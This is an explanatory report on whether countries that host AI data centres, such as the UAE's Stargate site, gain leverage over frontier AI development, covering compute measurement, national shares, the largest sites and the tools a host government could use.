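# Do countries that host AI data centres gain leverage over frontier AI development?

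## What is compute hosting, and what would count as leverage?

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, use enormous amounts of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use data centres that can each draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city, most of them in the United States. Other governments want data centres like these in their own countries. In Abu Dhabi, a state-backed company is building a very large one for OpenAI, and the European Commission has a programme for what it calls AI gigafactories.

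A country hosts compute when such a site stands on its territory, whoever owns the building, the chips or the models. Governments give hosting a lot of attention. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, checked 117 policy documents against a list of 137 elements that go into building and running AI, from helium to chip design. About a third of the references went to four elements, one of which was hosting jurisdiction and data governance. Some of this interest is economic, and some comes from a belief that a country with the machines inside its borders will have a say in how AI develops.

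### What a data centre contains

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share a hardware owner or an operator and run chips specialised for AI. These chips do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia supplies most of them, while Google and Amazon also design their own. The chips sit close together in cabinets called racks so that they can exchange data quickly, and this density causes much of the engineering difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack a little over two metres tall holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, and chillers or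 cooling towers outside release the heat. A substation brings in the power, and diesel generators provide backup.

The industry describes a site's size in megawatts or gigawatts, which measure how much electricity it can take and only indirectly how much computing it can do. The relevant figure here is IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment. The whole facility needs 20 to 50% more, mainly for cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts IT power to a number of chips by multiplying the power of one chip by about 1.74, to account for the servers and networking around it, and dividing IT power by the result. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs about 1,740 watts, and a gigawatt of IT power supports about 575,000 such chips.

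Chips differ a good deal in speed, so Epoch AI converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, after an Nvidia chip of 2022. The conversion uses peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the format in which most frontier training runs:

H100-equivalents = (number of chips × operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the Abu Dhabi site will have 1 gigawatt of IT power and 4 × 10^21 operations per second in early 2028, or about 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* projects 4.2 million H100-equivalents from 2 gigawatts at a site in Shackelford County, Texas, which is nearly the same ratio of computing capacity to power.

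The figure of two million H100-equivalents per gigawatt is for chips of the next year or two, and does not apply to every site. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi should hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.3 million per gigawatt. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest in the world by IT power, has about 0.8 million per gigawatt. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a government that announces a gigawatt has said little about compute unless it also says which chips will be installed and when.

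Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works. For most hosts, then, around two-thirds of the investment is imported equipment.

### Training and inference

Training produces a model and occupies a large number of chips for weeks at a time. Inference is running the finished model, either for customers or for further research. The same site can do both. Developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments that never become a product. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

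A host that interrupts inference makes the developer lose customers and revenue, while interrupting training or experiments delays the developer's next model. Inference does not have to happen close to the user. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer.

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, sorts countries by the types of AI chip that six large cloud companies rented out there in October 2023. "Compute North" countries had chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries had older chips more suited to inference, and "Compute Desert" countries had no public cloud AI compute. The paper covers types of chip but not quantities, which the cloud companies keep confidential, so a Compute North country has the right sort of hardware for training but may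 not have enough to train a large model.

### The parties to one site

A data centre usually involves several parties, such as the company that owns the chips and the developer that rents them. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, including some of the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which own most AI chips. Contracts for a site are often secret, so outsiders may not know which developer uses it, or how much of it.

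G42, an Emirati AI firm, is building Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Commits to Giant U.A.E. Data Center in Global Expansion* describes G42 as controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national-security adviser and the president's brother. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the site. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips too.

| Party | At Stargate UAE | What it could withhold |
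|---|---|---|
| Host country | United Arab Emirates | Permits, grid power, legal permission to operate |
| Building owner | G42 | The premises |
| Chip owner | Probably G42 | The installed hardware |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Day-to-day running of the machines |
| Developer | OpenAI | Its custom, and access to its models |
| Chip designer | Nvidia | New chips |
| Licensing state | United States | Permission to export the chips |

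The licensing state, in the bottom row, is easy to overlook because it has no physical presence at the site. Advanced American chips need an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship them to a given buyer or country. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) reports that the US had earlier restricted such exports to the UAE because of its close ties to China. Reported agreements would let G42 or Oracle acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. At 1,740 watts each, a year's supply would fill roughly 175 megawatts of capacity. If the reported figure is right and still holds, the licence limits the growth of a one-gigawatt site more tightly than construction speed does.

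By comparison, Amazon owns the New Carlisle data centre and Anthropic uses it. Both companies, the land and the licensing authority are American. Hosting becomes a political question mainly when these roles are split between countries.

### Territory, provider and chip maker

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides a country's hold over compute into three levels: how much AI compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. The paper applies these levels to nine cloud providers with about 70% of the global market, and finds that who has "compute sovereignty" depends on the level used. The right level to use depends on what the government wants to be safe from.

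Stargate UAE is on Emirati territory and uses chips from an American vendor. The middle level is divided between the two countries, since an Emirati firm owns the buildings and American firms run them. This division matters a great deal if one accepts the definition in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), which equates sovereignty with operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on those decisions.

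Liu and Turobov make a related distinction between positions a country holds because firms are headquartered there and positions it holds because the activity takes place on its territory. Switzerland has nine positions in the AI supply chain through its firms and one through its territory, while Vietnam has one through its firms and four through its territory. A foreign-owned data centre gives its host country a territorial position. Liu and Turobov stress that neither link by itself establishes government control.

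Each link corresponds to a legal claim. Under international law, a state may assert jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals and companies when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value. The figure is rough because data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024 and projects with 36% of the value had no identifiable operator. Still, it means that for roughly half of foreign capacity, the host and Washington can both claim authority over the same machines. Whose claim prevails depends on enforcement power, existing agreements and whether the company cooperates.

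### A test for leverage

Leverage, as used here, is the ability to change what a developer or another state does by credibly threatening a loss or offering a gain. Jurisdiction may help a host gain leverage, but it is not itself leverage. A government can have the legal right to close a data centre and still gain nothing by threatening to, because leverage depends on how much the host and its target would each lose if the host acted, and on whether the target believes the threat.

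The other side's loss can be estimated roughly in money. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States, worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay in opening cost $543 million, a little over 5% of that value. Doubling electricity prices would cost less. Closing a site that is already running should cost more than delaying one, since a facility of that size brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. For a developer, the measure of loss is the share of its compute at risk. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would equal about a seventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what it uses now.

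How much a host would lose by shutting down a data centre depends heavily on who owns what (see the table above). If G42 owns both the buildings and the chips, an Emirati order to switch them off would idle Emirati capital, which Epoch AI estimates at about $7.6 billion for the first phase alone. The UAE would also put its next export licence at risk. A host that had only leased out land would have much less to lose, though it would probably also have less influence over how the site runs.

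Belief is the hardest of these to measure, and a government can damage it with its own public statements. When the UAE's first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips arrived in May 2026, its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said of American technology, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it" (Essaid, 2026, *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*). Such an assurance may well help get chips delivered, but it also makes a threat to turn elsewhere less convincing. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues more generally that others can disregard a country's rules when it has no computing capacity of its own to fall back on.

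A host can gain leverage through offers as well as threats, and what it can offer is speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE and 24 in the United States, not counting any delay from the war in Iran. They argue that governments able to shorten approvals have some room to influence the terms they agree with data centre companies.

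### Leverage over what?

A host might want to affect the pace of frontier training, the rules developers follow, or its own access to AI, and success with one implies little about the others.

Leverage over the pace of frontier development is the hardest kind to gain. A host country can slow development only if its data centres run training or research that the developer cannot quickly move elsewhere. A country that hosts only inference therefore has almost no influence over pace, however many megawatts it supplies.

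The academic case that hosting gives countries leverage is strongest for rule-making. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that states with compute on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI systems, because laws aimed at machines abroad are hard to enforce and other states may contest them. A regulator could, for example, require checks when a model and its data arrive at the data centre. This would matter most to countries that have neither AI developers, as the United States does, nor a market as large as the European Union's. The leverage seems limited, though, because such a check applies only to what runs at that site, and a developer that dislikes it may run the model elsewhere.

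Access is a more modest goal, and some hosts have already negotiated for it. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised that the UAE would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. It is less clear that this reflects leverage, since a country that pays for a data centre and receives a service in return may simply have bought that service. Hosting the machines locally also does not end a country's dependence on the supplier. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that the "sovereign" packages Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments increase domestic control in some respects but often just change the form of that dependence.

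Informed people disagree about how much leverage hosting gives a country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that "the countries that host the buildout will shape the future of AI", including who controls it and what values it contains. Richardson and colleagues argue, in effect, that a domestic data centre guarantees little if a foreign company runs it. Brookings (2026) argues that there are choke points at many other stages, from minerals to talent, so it advises governments to manage their dependence through alliances.

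## Where is frontier AI trained and run today?

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and its share of new compute is rising. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the US has received 72% of all AI compute since 2022. China has about 10%, including domestic production. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), put the US share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. By this measure, other governments' efforts to attract data centres had not reduced the concentration by mid-2026.

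### National shares of compute

Epoch AI's estimate relies on customs records. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, mounting the silicon and its memory together for use in servers, so trade records from that point on show where most of the world's supply goes. Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that the database also uses domestic production figures, which cover chips that never cross a border. The result is a running total of chips delivered to each country, but it does not show whether those chips have been switched on.

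The American and Chinese figures leave about 18% for all other countries, which Epoch AI's summary does not break down further. *Compute Forecast*, by Europe 2031, a project that writes scenarios about Europe's future with AI, assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of world compute, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. The project's list of sites points to about 2 gigawatts in Europe by the end of 2026, compared with some 30 gigawatts worldwide at the start of that year. The world total has grown a good deal since then, so 5% may be generous.

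The Gulf's share is less certain, but it seems unlikely to exceed a few per cent. It must be well below the remaining 13%, which also covers Japan, India, Malaysia, South Korea and many other countries. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi site, at 253,000 H100-equivalents, would be about 1.3% of the roughly 20 million that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and a smaller percentage of today's total. Other Gulf sites would add some capacity.

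China's share of AI computing capacity ranges from about 5% to 18%, depending on the unit. 何 puts it at 18% by number of chips and about 10% by computing performance, and attributes the gap to China's greater reliance on weaker chips and to export controls. Europe 2031 puts it at 11.5% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

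An earlier count found nearly the same American share using a different method. In May 2025, Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI clusters it knew of (groups of chips that work together as one large computer) and found about three-quarters of the total in the United States and 15% in China. Researchers had to find each cluster individually, through company announcements, news reports and similar traces, and they had found perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Customs records cover far more of the supply but cannot show which building or company received the chips. The cluster count also covers only what existed in one month, while the customs estimate covers deliveries over several years.

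Timing probably explains part of why China did better in the cluster count, because American purchases have pulled further ahead since May 2025. A list of known clusters could also miss a lot of American capacity in smaller data centres. Chinese secrecy is a poor explanation, since hidden clusters would make China's share look too small. For that reason the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same Epoch AI data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

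Smuggling makes customs records less reliable. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. That implies a Chinese total of around two million, or a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide, so the 10% estimate appears to include smuggled chips already.

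### Owners and users

The smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Epoch AI notes that current American export controls generally permit these rentals, with some restrictions. A chip in Malaysia can therefore count towards Malaysia's share while a company in Beijing uses it. Similar differences between where chips are, who owns them and who uses them occur throughout the industry.

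Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The similarity to the 72% that went to the United States is a coincidence. The hyperscalers are all American, but they also own chips abroad. Oracle, for example, has a site in Batam, Indonesia. Other companies, such as SpaceXAI (the AI business that SpaceX acquired with the developer xAI), own some of the largest sites in the United States.

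The use of AI compute is much less concentrated than its ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. These estimates are tentative. The one for OpenAI is the firmest because the company disclosed its data centre capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had somewhat over a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

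The amount of compute that Google and Meta devote to frontier AI is harder to estimate. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, but both companies use many of their chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and Google rents out many others. Epoch AI's first guess is that each company's frontier division gets around half of the company's compute.

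The total number of chips running is also uncertain, because chips take time to install. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be 11% of the running total in the first case and 14% in the second.

A country's share of AI compute is a poor guide to its share of frontier AI. More than half of the world's AI chips were probably used for other purposes at the end of 2025, such as running recommendation systems or smaller developers' models. A country might have 5% of the world's compute and no frontier training. Compute share could become a better guide if OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculates that if the two quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, a combined share of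 20% would double in two and a half years.

Some frontier inference runs on capacity that these estimates don't assign to any particular company. Cloud companies such as Microsoft sell access to OpenAI and Anthropic models from their own servers, which may account for up to another 5% of world compute. OpenAI receives a share of some of the revenue but does not control the servers. If a government shut down such a site, it would affect the cloud company first.

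### The largest sites

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five with the most computing capacity are all in the United States and together have 28% of that power.

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Owner | Listed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 | Oracle | OpenAI |
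| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | 676 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 769,000 | 636 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

The users come from a slightly older Epoch AI dataset, compiled in June 2026. They can change quickly. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, with around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceXAI thus became the landlord of one of its main competitors. (Cursor, the third user of Colossus 2, makes a coding tool.)

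The order also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first by power on 6 November, with Colossus 2 second at 946 megawatts. The newer figures put Colossus 2 first. Either ranking could be wrong, because Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and Colossus 2 leads by a factor of only 1.2. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 held it in February 2025 with 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than a seventh of what Colossus 2 has now.

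In the June dataset, the largest site running outside the United States was DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents and no listed user. An Alibaba site at Zhangbei in China had about 130,000, and a site at Sines in Portugal, which Microsoft uses, had 32,000.

The dataset lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or SpaceXAI as a user at about two dozen sites, all but one of them in the United States. The exception, the site in Abu Dhabi, had no chips running at the time. Its builder, G42, was also listed as a user of Lake Mariner, a data centre in New York State that it shared with Anthropic.

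The leading developers may still run AI abroad at sites missing from Epoch AI's data. In September 2026, the data covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The threshold for inclusion is roughly 100 megawatts at full size. Smaller facilities are hard to find, but together they use a lot of power and could handle much inference. The threshold does not explain why so few large foreign sites appear, though, because Epoch AI sets it lower outside the United States.

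### Where developers train their models

Epoch AI's site data do not link individual models to individual data centres, so they do not establish where any recent frontier model was trained. Knowing who uses a data centre is not enough to determine what they do there, because, as Epoch AI points out, one facility can run many jobs at once or serve several customers.

Some statements indicate which sites companies intended to use for training. Epoch AI's cluster database quotes an announcement that the first 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 were for training, and records that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would train its Llama models at a site in Louisiana. These statements do not show which models, if any, were trained at either site.

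Even the amount of computation used to train many models is unknown. Our World in Data reports that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for it, and that many of these are the newest leading models. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

That estimate gives a rough idea of how large a site such a model needs. Suppose a developer used 250,000 H100-equivalents and got a third of their peak speed on average, which is an assumption. The run would then take:

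9.4 × 10^26 ÷ (250,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 1/3) ≈ 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days

By mid-June 2026, nine sites in Epoch AI's data had at least 250,000 H100-equivalents running, eight in the United States and one in Malaysia. Epoch listed OpenAI as a user of three of the US sites, in Texas, Georgia and Wisconsin. This suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in the United States, although a smaller site elsewhere could have done the work over a longer period.

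By the same arithmetic, the first phase in Abu Dhabi would be just large enough for a run of this size if OpenAI used all of it for training. A country therefore does not need a large share of world compute to host one important training run.

### Capacity that does not exist yet

Companies had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. A ranking of countries by compute that circulated that year credited the United Arab Emirates alone with more than 23 million, so that figure cannot have been a count of working chips.

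Nearly all of the UAE's total probably came from two entries in Epoch AI's cluster database, which add up to 22.5 million H100-equivalents. The full 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi is listed at 20 million, with completion expected in 2030. Stargate UAE, at 1 gigawatt, is listed at 2.5 million, with completion expected in 2029. Epoch AI marked both as "Planned" and warned that it had estimated their performance from the stated power capacity and expected completion date. It called the Stargate UAE figure a "very very rough guess".

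Adding the two figures also seems to count some capacity twice, because Stargate UAE is part of the 5-gigawatt campus and the entry for the campus already covers all 5 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's data on individual sites show no computing capacity at the Abu Dhabi site in November 2025. Epoch AI expects 2 million H100-equivalents there in early 2028. The ranking's 2025 figure for the UAE is more than eleven times that forecast.

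Other countries' totals could be inflated in the same way as the UAE's. The cluster database lists 5.1 million H100-equivalents for the second phase of a project at Neom in Saudi Arabia, planned for 2031, a date Epoch AI also calls a rough guess. It lists another 5.1 million for a proposed 3-gigawatt project in South Korea. For the United States, it includes a rumoured Meta campus with 20 million, the same as the Abu Dhabi campus, and marks it "Unlikely". Adding up the column without checking each entry's status would therefore count speculative projects together with working machines.

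The Federal Reserve handles the same data more carefully, charting existing clusters up to July 2025 separately from planned expansion up to 2030. It leaves China out of the chart of planned expansion because there is too little information about Chinese plans.

Planned capacity can far exceed operating capacity, even at sites where construction is well under way. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity of any that Epoch AI tracks, at 2,263 megawatts, but it is not among the five largest operating today. Stargate New Mexico ranks third by planned capacity, at 1,750 megawatts, and had nothing running when Epoch AI recorded its status in February 2026. The five largest sites are all in the United States, whether ranked by planned or operating capacity.

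## What could a host country do with the data centres on its soil?

A government's options depend on whether a data centre is running yet. Before a site opens, officials can refuse or delay its permit or grid connection. Afterwards, they can tax the site, regulate its operator, inspect it, reserve part of its capacity, cut its power or seize its equipment. The table gives a rough judgement of each option.

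| Tool | Who loses first | Speed | Main cost to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or delaying permits and grid connections | Companies with planned sites | Immediate for new plans, no effect on running sites | Investment that goes to other countries |
| Tax | Owners of the site and chips | Years | Some later investment, set against the revenue |
| Rules on operators | Operators and developers | Months or years, while a law passes | Enforcement, some later investment |
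| Inspection | Developers with secrets to protect | Days or weeks | Little money, some trust |
| Reserving capacity | The developer that rents the site | Slow by contract, fast by decree | Rent, if local users pay less |
| Cutting power | The developer and its customers | Minutes, or longer with backup power | Electricity sales, rent, a reputation for reliability |
| Seizing equipment | The chip owner | Days | Future chips and most foreign investment |

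The measures that work fastest also harm the host most. Limiting new sites does much less harm, and several governments have tried it.

### Limits on new sites

Singapore had a moratorium on new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and many companies built nearby instead. Johor, the Malaysian state across a one-kilometre causeway, had a reported 10 megawatts of running capacity at the start. Four years later it had 1.6 to 2 gigawatts, including early-stage projects, according to Mallesons' *Can the data centre goldrush go green*. Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore's data centre investment prospects dim, says report* describes a "rapid migration" to Johor and to Batam in Indonesia, but also mentions cheaper electricity and labour there, so the moratorium was not the only cause. Pinsent Masons' *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies* reports that Malaysia as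 a whole has almost 13 gigawatts in development, compared with about 1.4 gigawatts running in Singapore.

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this suited the needs of the electricity system. The regulator considered a moratorium inappropriate, but the criteria were so strict that William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* calls the result a de facto moratorium. The regulator replaced the rule in December 2025. According to DC Byte's *Ireland reopens the grid for data centres* (2026), a new site that wants more than 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts) must now have enough generation nearby to cover its whole grid connection, choose a part of the grid with spare capacity, and match 80% of its yearly demand with investment in Irish renewable energy.

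Ireland thus used its scarce grid capacity to make companies pay for new power plants. This gives it leverage if companies accept the terms and build. However, the policy applies only to new connection applications, as Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) explains.

In February 2022 the Dutch government stopped new very large data centres for nine months while it wrote national rules. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch call a halt to new massive data centres* (2022) reported that the ban did not cover the most controversial project, Meta's planned 200-megawatt campus at Zeewolde. The local council had already approved the plan, but the state owned some of the land. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch govt removes zoning permission for Zeewolde land*, the Senate paused the sale, lawmakers voted in March 2022 to stop any preparation of the site, and a month later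 the government said it did not plan to sell "at this time". Meta cancelled the project. In September 2023 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, also struck down the zoning plan, so no other company could revive it, according to NL Times' *Court strikes down Meta's data center plans in Zeewolde* (2023).

Dutch institutions could clearly stop a data centre, but it is less clear that any of them could have bargained with Meta. To trade a permit for concessions, a government has to be able to guarantee the permit, and no Dutch institution could promise that the others would agree.

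Thailand's government may not have had the power to stop data centre construction. In September 2026, after complaints about a data centre next to a Bangkok hospital, officials discovered that companies could apply for permits for data centres by classifying them as warehouses. Stan (2026), in *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running*, reported that the country had stopped work on 49 sites, while 35 were operating and 117 were awaiting approval. But the senior planning official Danucha Pichayanan told the news agency AFP, "We don't have the power to suspend the construction". The government had only asked for cooperation, according to Gulf Times' *Thailand moves to tighten data centre rules* (2026).

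Danucha expected new rules within a month. EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects* (2026) reported that a draft requirement to reuse at least 80% of cooling-tower wastewater was still awaiting approval in early November. Thailand also had a lot of investment to lose, because its Board of Investment had approved AI and data centre projects worth about $27 billion in the first half of 2026.

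In all four countries the dispute was about electricity, water or land. Where governments obtained anything, it concerned these same resources. Singapore, for example, required applicants in its latest round to use at least 50% green energy. None of this affected how anyone trained a frontier model, so these cases are little evidence that a host country could influence training.

A host country can impose real costs on a company by delaying its data centre, at little expense to itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $178 million over its life, and an eighteen-month delay $877 million. The threat is weaker in countries where projects are already slow. Companies in the Netherlands reportedly wait up to ten years for a grid connection, so a hostile official there can add little to the delay they already expect.

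### Tools against a running site

Higher taxes would raise money for the host and drive away investment only gradually. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, removing typical state tax incentives costs the same American site $338 million, or about 3% of its lifetime value. A company would probably pay that much rather than abandon a working data centre, but it might build the next one elsewhere. Malaysia offers tax allowances of 60 to 100% of qualifying capital spending on projects that meet its efficiency requirements, so a neighbour that raises taxes faces competition for new projects. Even a successful tax changes only how the profits are divided, because a developer that pays it can go on building the same models.

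A host country can also impose broader rules on operators. A bill in Singapore would require a licence for every data centre of 3 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company that broke the rules could be fined S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is greater. Cloud companies that earn more than S$100 million a year from users in Singapore would need a separate licence, wherever they are based.

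Much of Singapore's power over cloud companies would come from their customers in Singapore, and it would keep that part even if the servers were in Johor. A country with a huge data centre but few customers would find this model hard to copy, because a penalty of a tenth of local turnover would be small.

A host country can inspect data centres on its own soil more easily than those abroad. Inspectors can count racks and read electricity meters, but they would need the operator's records to learn which model is being trained. Developers also guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and might refuse to put their best models in a country whose officials want access to the machines.

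A host could also reserve capacity for its own companies and ministries. A fifth of the first phase in Abu Dhabi, for example, would be about 50,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI would lose that capacity, while the chip owner would lose money only if local users paid less than OpenAI. The host would then need AI models to run on the reserved chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a local copy of a frontier model falls behind unless the developer keeps supplying new versions.

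The fastest way for a host country to hurt a data centre is to cut its power. On figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, three months without power would cost a 100-megawatt site almost $600 million in revenue, more than the cost of opening a year late. The outage costs more because the site permanently loses that revenue while its chips age, whereas a site that opens late still gets its full working life.

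The host would lose the electricity sales and any rent or taxes that depend on the site's revenue, and other investors would notice. Backup generators would limit the disruption at first. Thailand's energy ministry complained in September that one Bangkok data centre was storing 200,000 litres of diesel underground without permission. A side effect of Ireland's new policy is that a site with enough generation to replace its whole grid connection can keep running when the grid operator disconnects it, so the government would need a legal order to close it.

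Seizure is the most drastic option. In Abu Dhabi there may be little to seize, since G42 probably owns the chips already. A government that took an American company's chips would have working hardware for a few years and little prospect of getting more. Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* calls this "strategic suicide" in normal economic conditions, but makes an exception for a serious escalation between the United States and China, when a host that changed sides with two million H100-equivalents might matter a great deal.

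### Sunk capital

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the strongest case that these tools together give host countries leverage. They argue that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. They expect countries that provide the infrastructure to have a substantial say over safety evaluations and permitted uses, although developers' home countries would have the first claim.

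In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain between multinational companies and host governments. The company gets good terms at the start, but power shifts to the government once the company has invested. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that this happens because the company's assets have in effect become hostages. A mining company, for instance, can threaten to stay away before it digs a mine, but it cannot move the mine afterwards.

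There was strong evidence for Vernon's theory in mining and oil, but it fits manufacturing less well. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no built-in shift of power to the host country. Where technology keeps changing and companies run their operations as one global system, the company's bargaining power erodes very slowly and may even grow.

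A data centre is partly like a mine and partly like a factory. About a third of its cost goes into land, buildings and utility works, which nobody can move. The rest goes into equipment that ages quickly and that the host cannot make. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips tend to arrive at the end of construction. The company may therefore have fairly little at stake until then.

This suggests that a host's hold over the company is greatest just after the chips arrive. It weakens as the chips age, and when the site needs a new generation of them, the government is again asking the company to invest. Kobrin's data are almost forty years old and include nothing like a data centre, but AI chips are a very clear case of changing technology. Unlike Vernon's host, which could wait for its position to improve, the host of a data centre would have to use its advantage within a few years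 or lose it.

### The comparison with oil

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain a position analogous to that of OPEC's oil exporters in energy markets. If a host could credibly take even a single-digit percentage of that infrastructure offline, they write, this "would likely be enough to inflict real costs". Gulf governments seem to think similarly. In *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, Soliman (2026) writes that they expect a major role in both energy and compute to bring them new geo-economic leverage.

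The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of such power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A state that can stop its own trade has influence over any partner that the interruption would badly hurt. Ernest Liu and David Yang have tested Hirschman's predictions on modern data. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Economic size is evidently a poor guide to this kind of power, and the same caution applies to measuring a host's leverage by its megawatts of data centres. The host also depends on trade, because it has to buy the chips it needs to sell compute.

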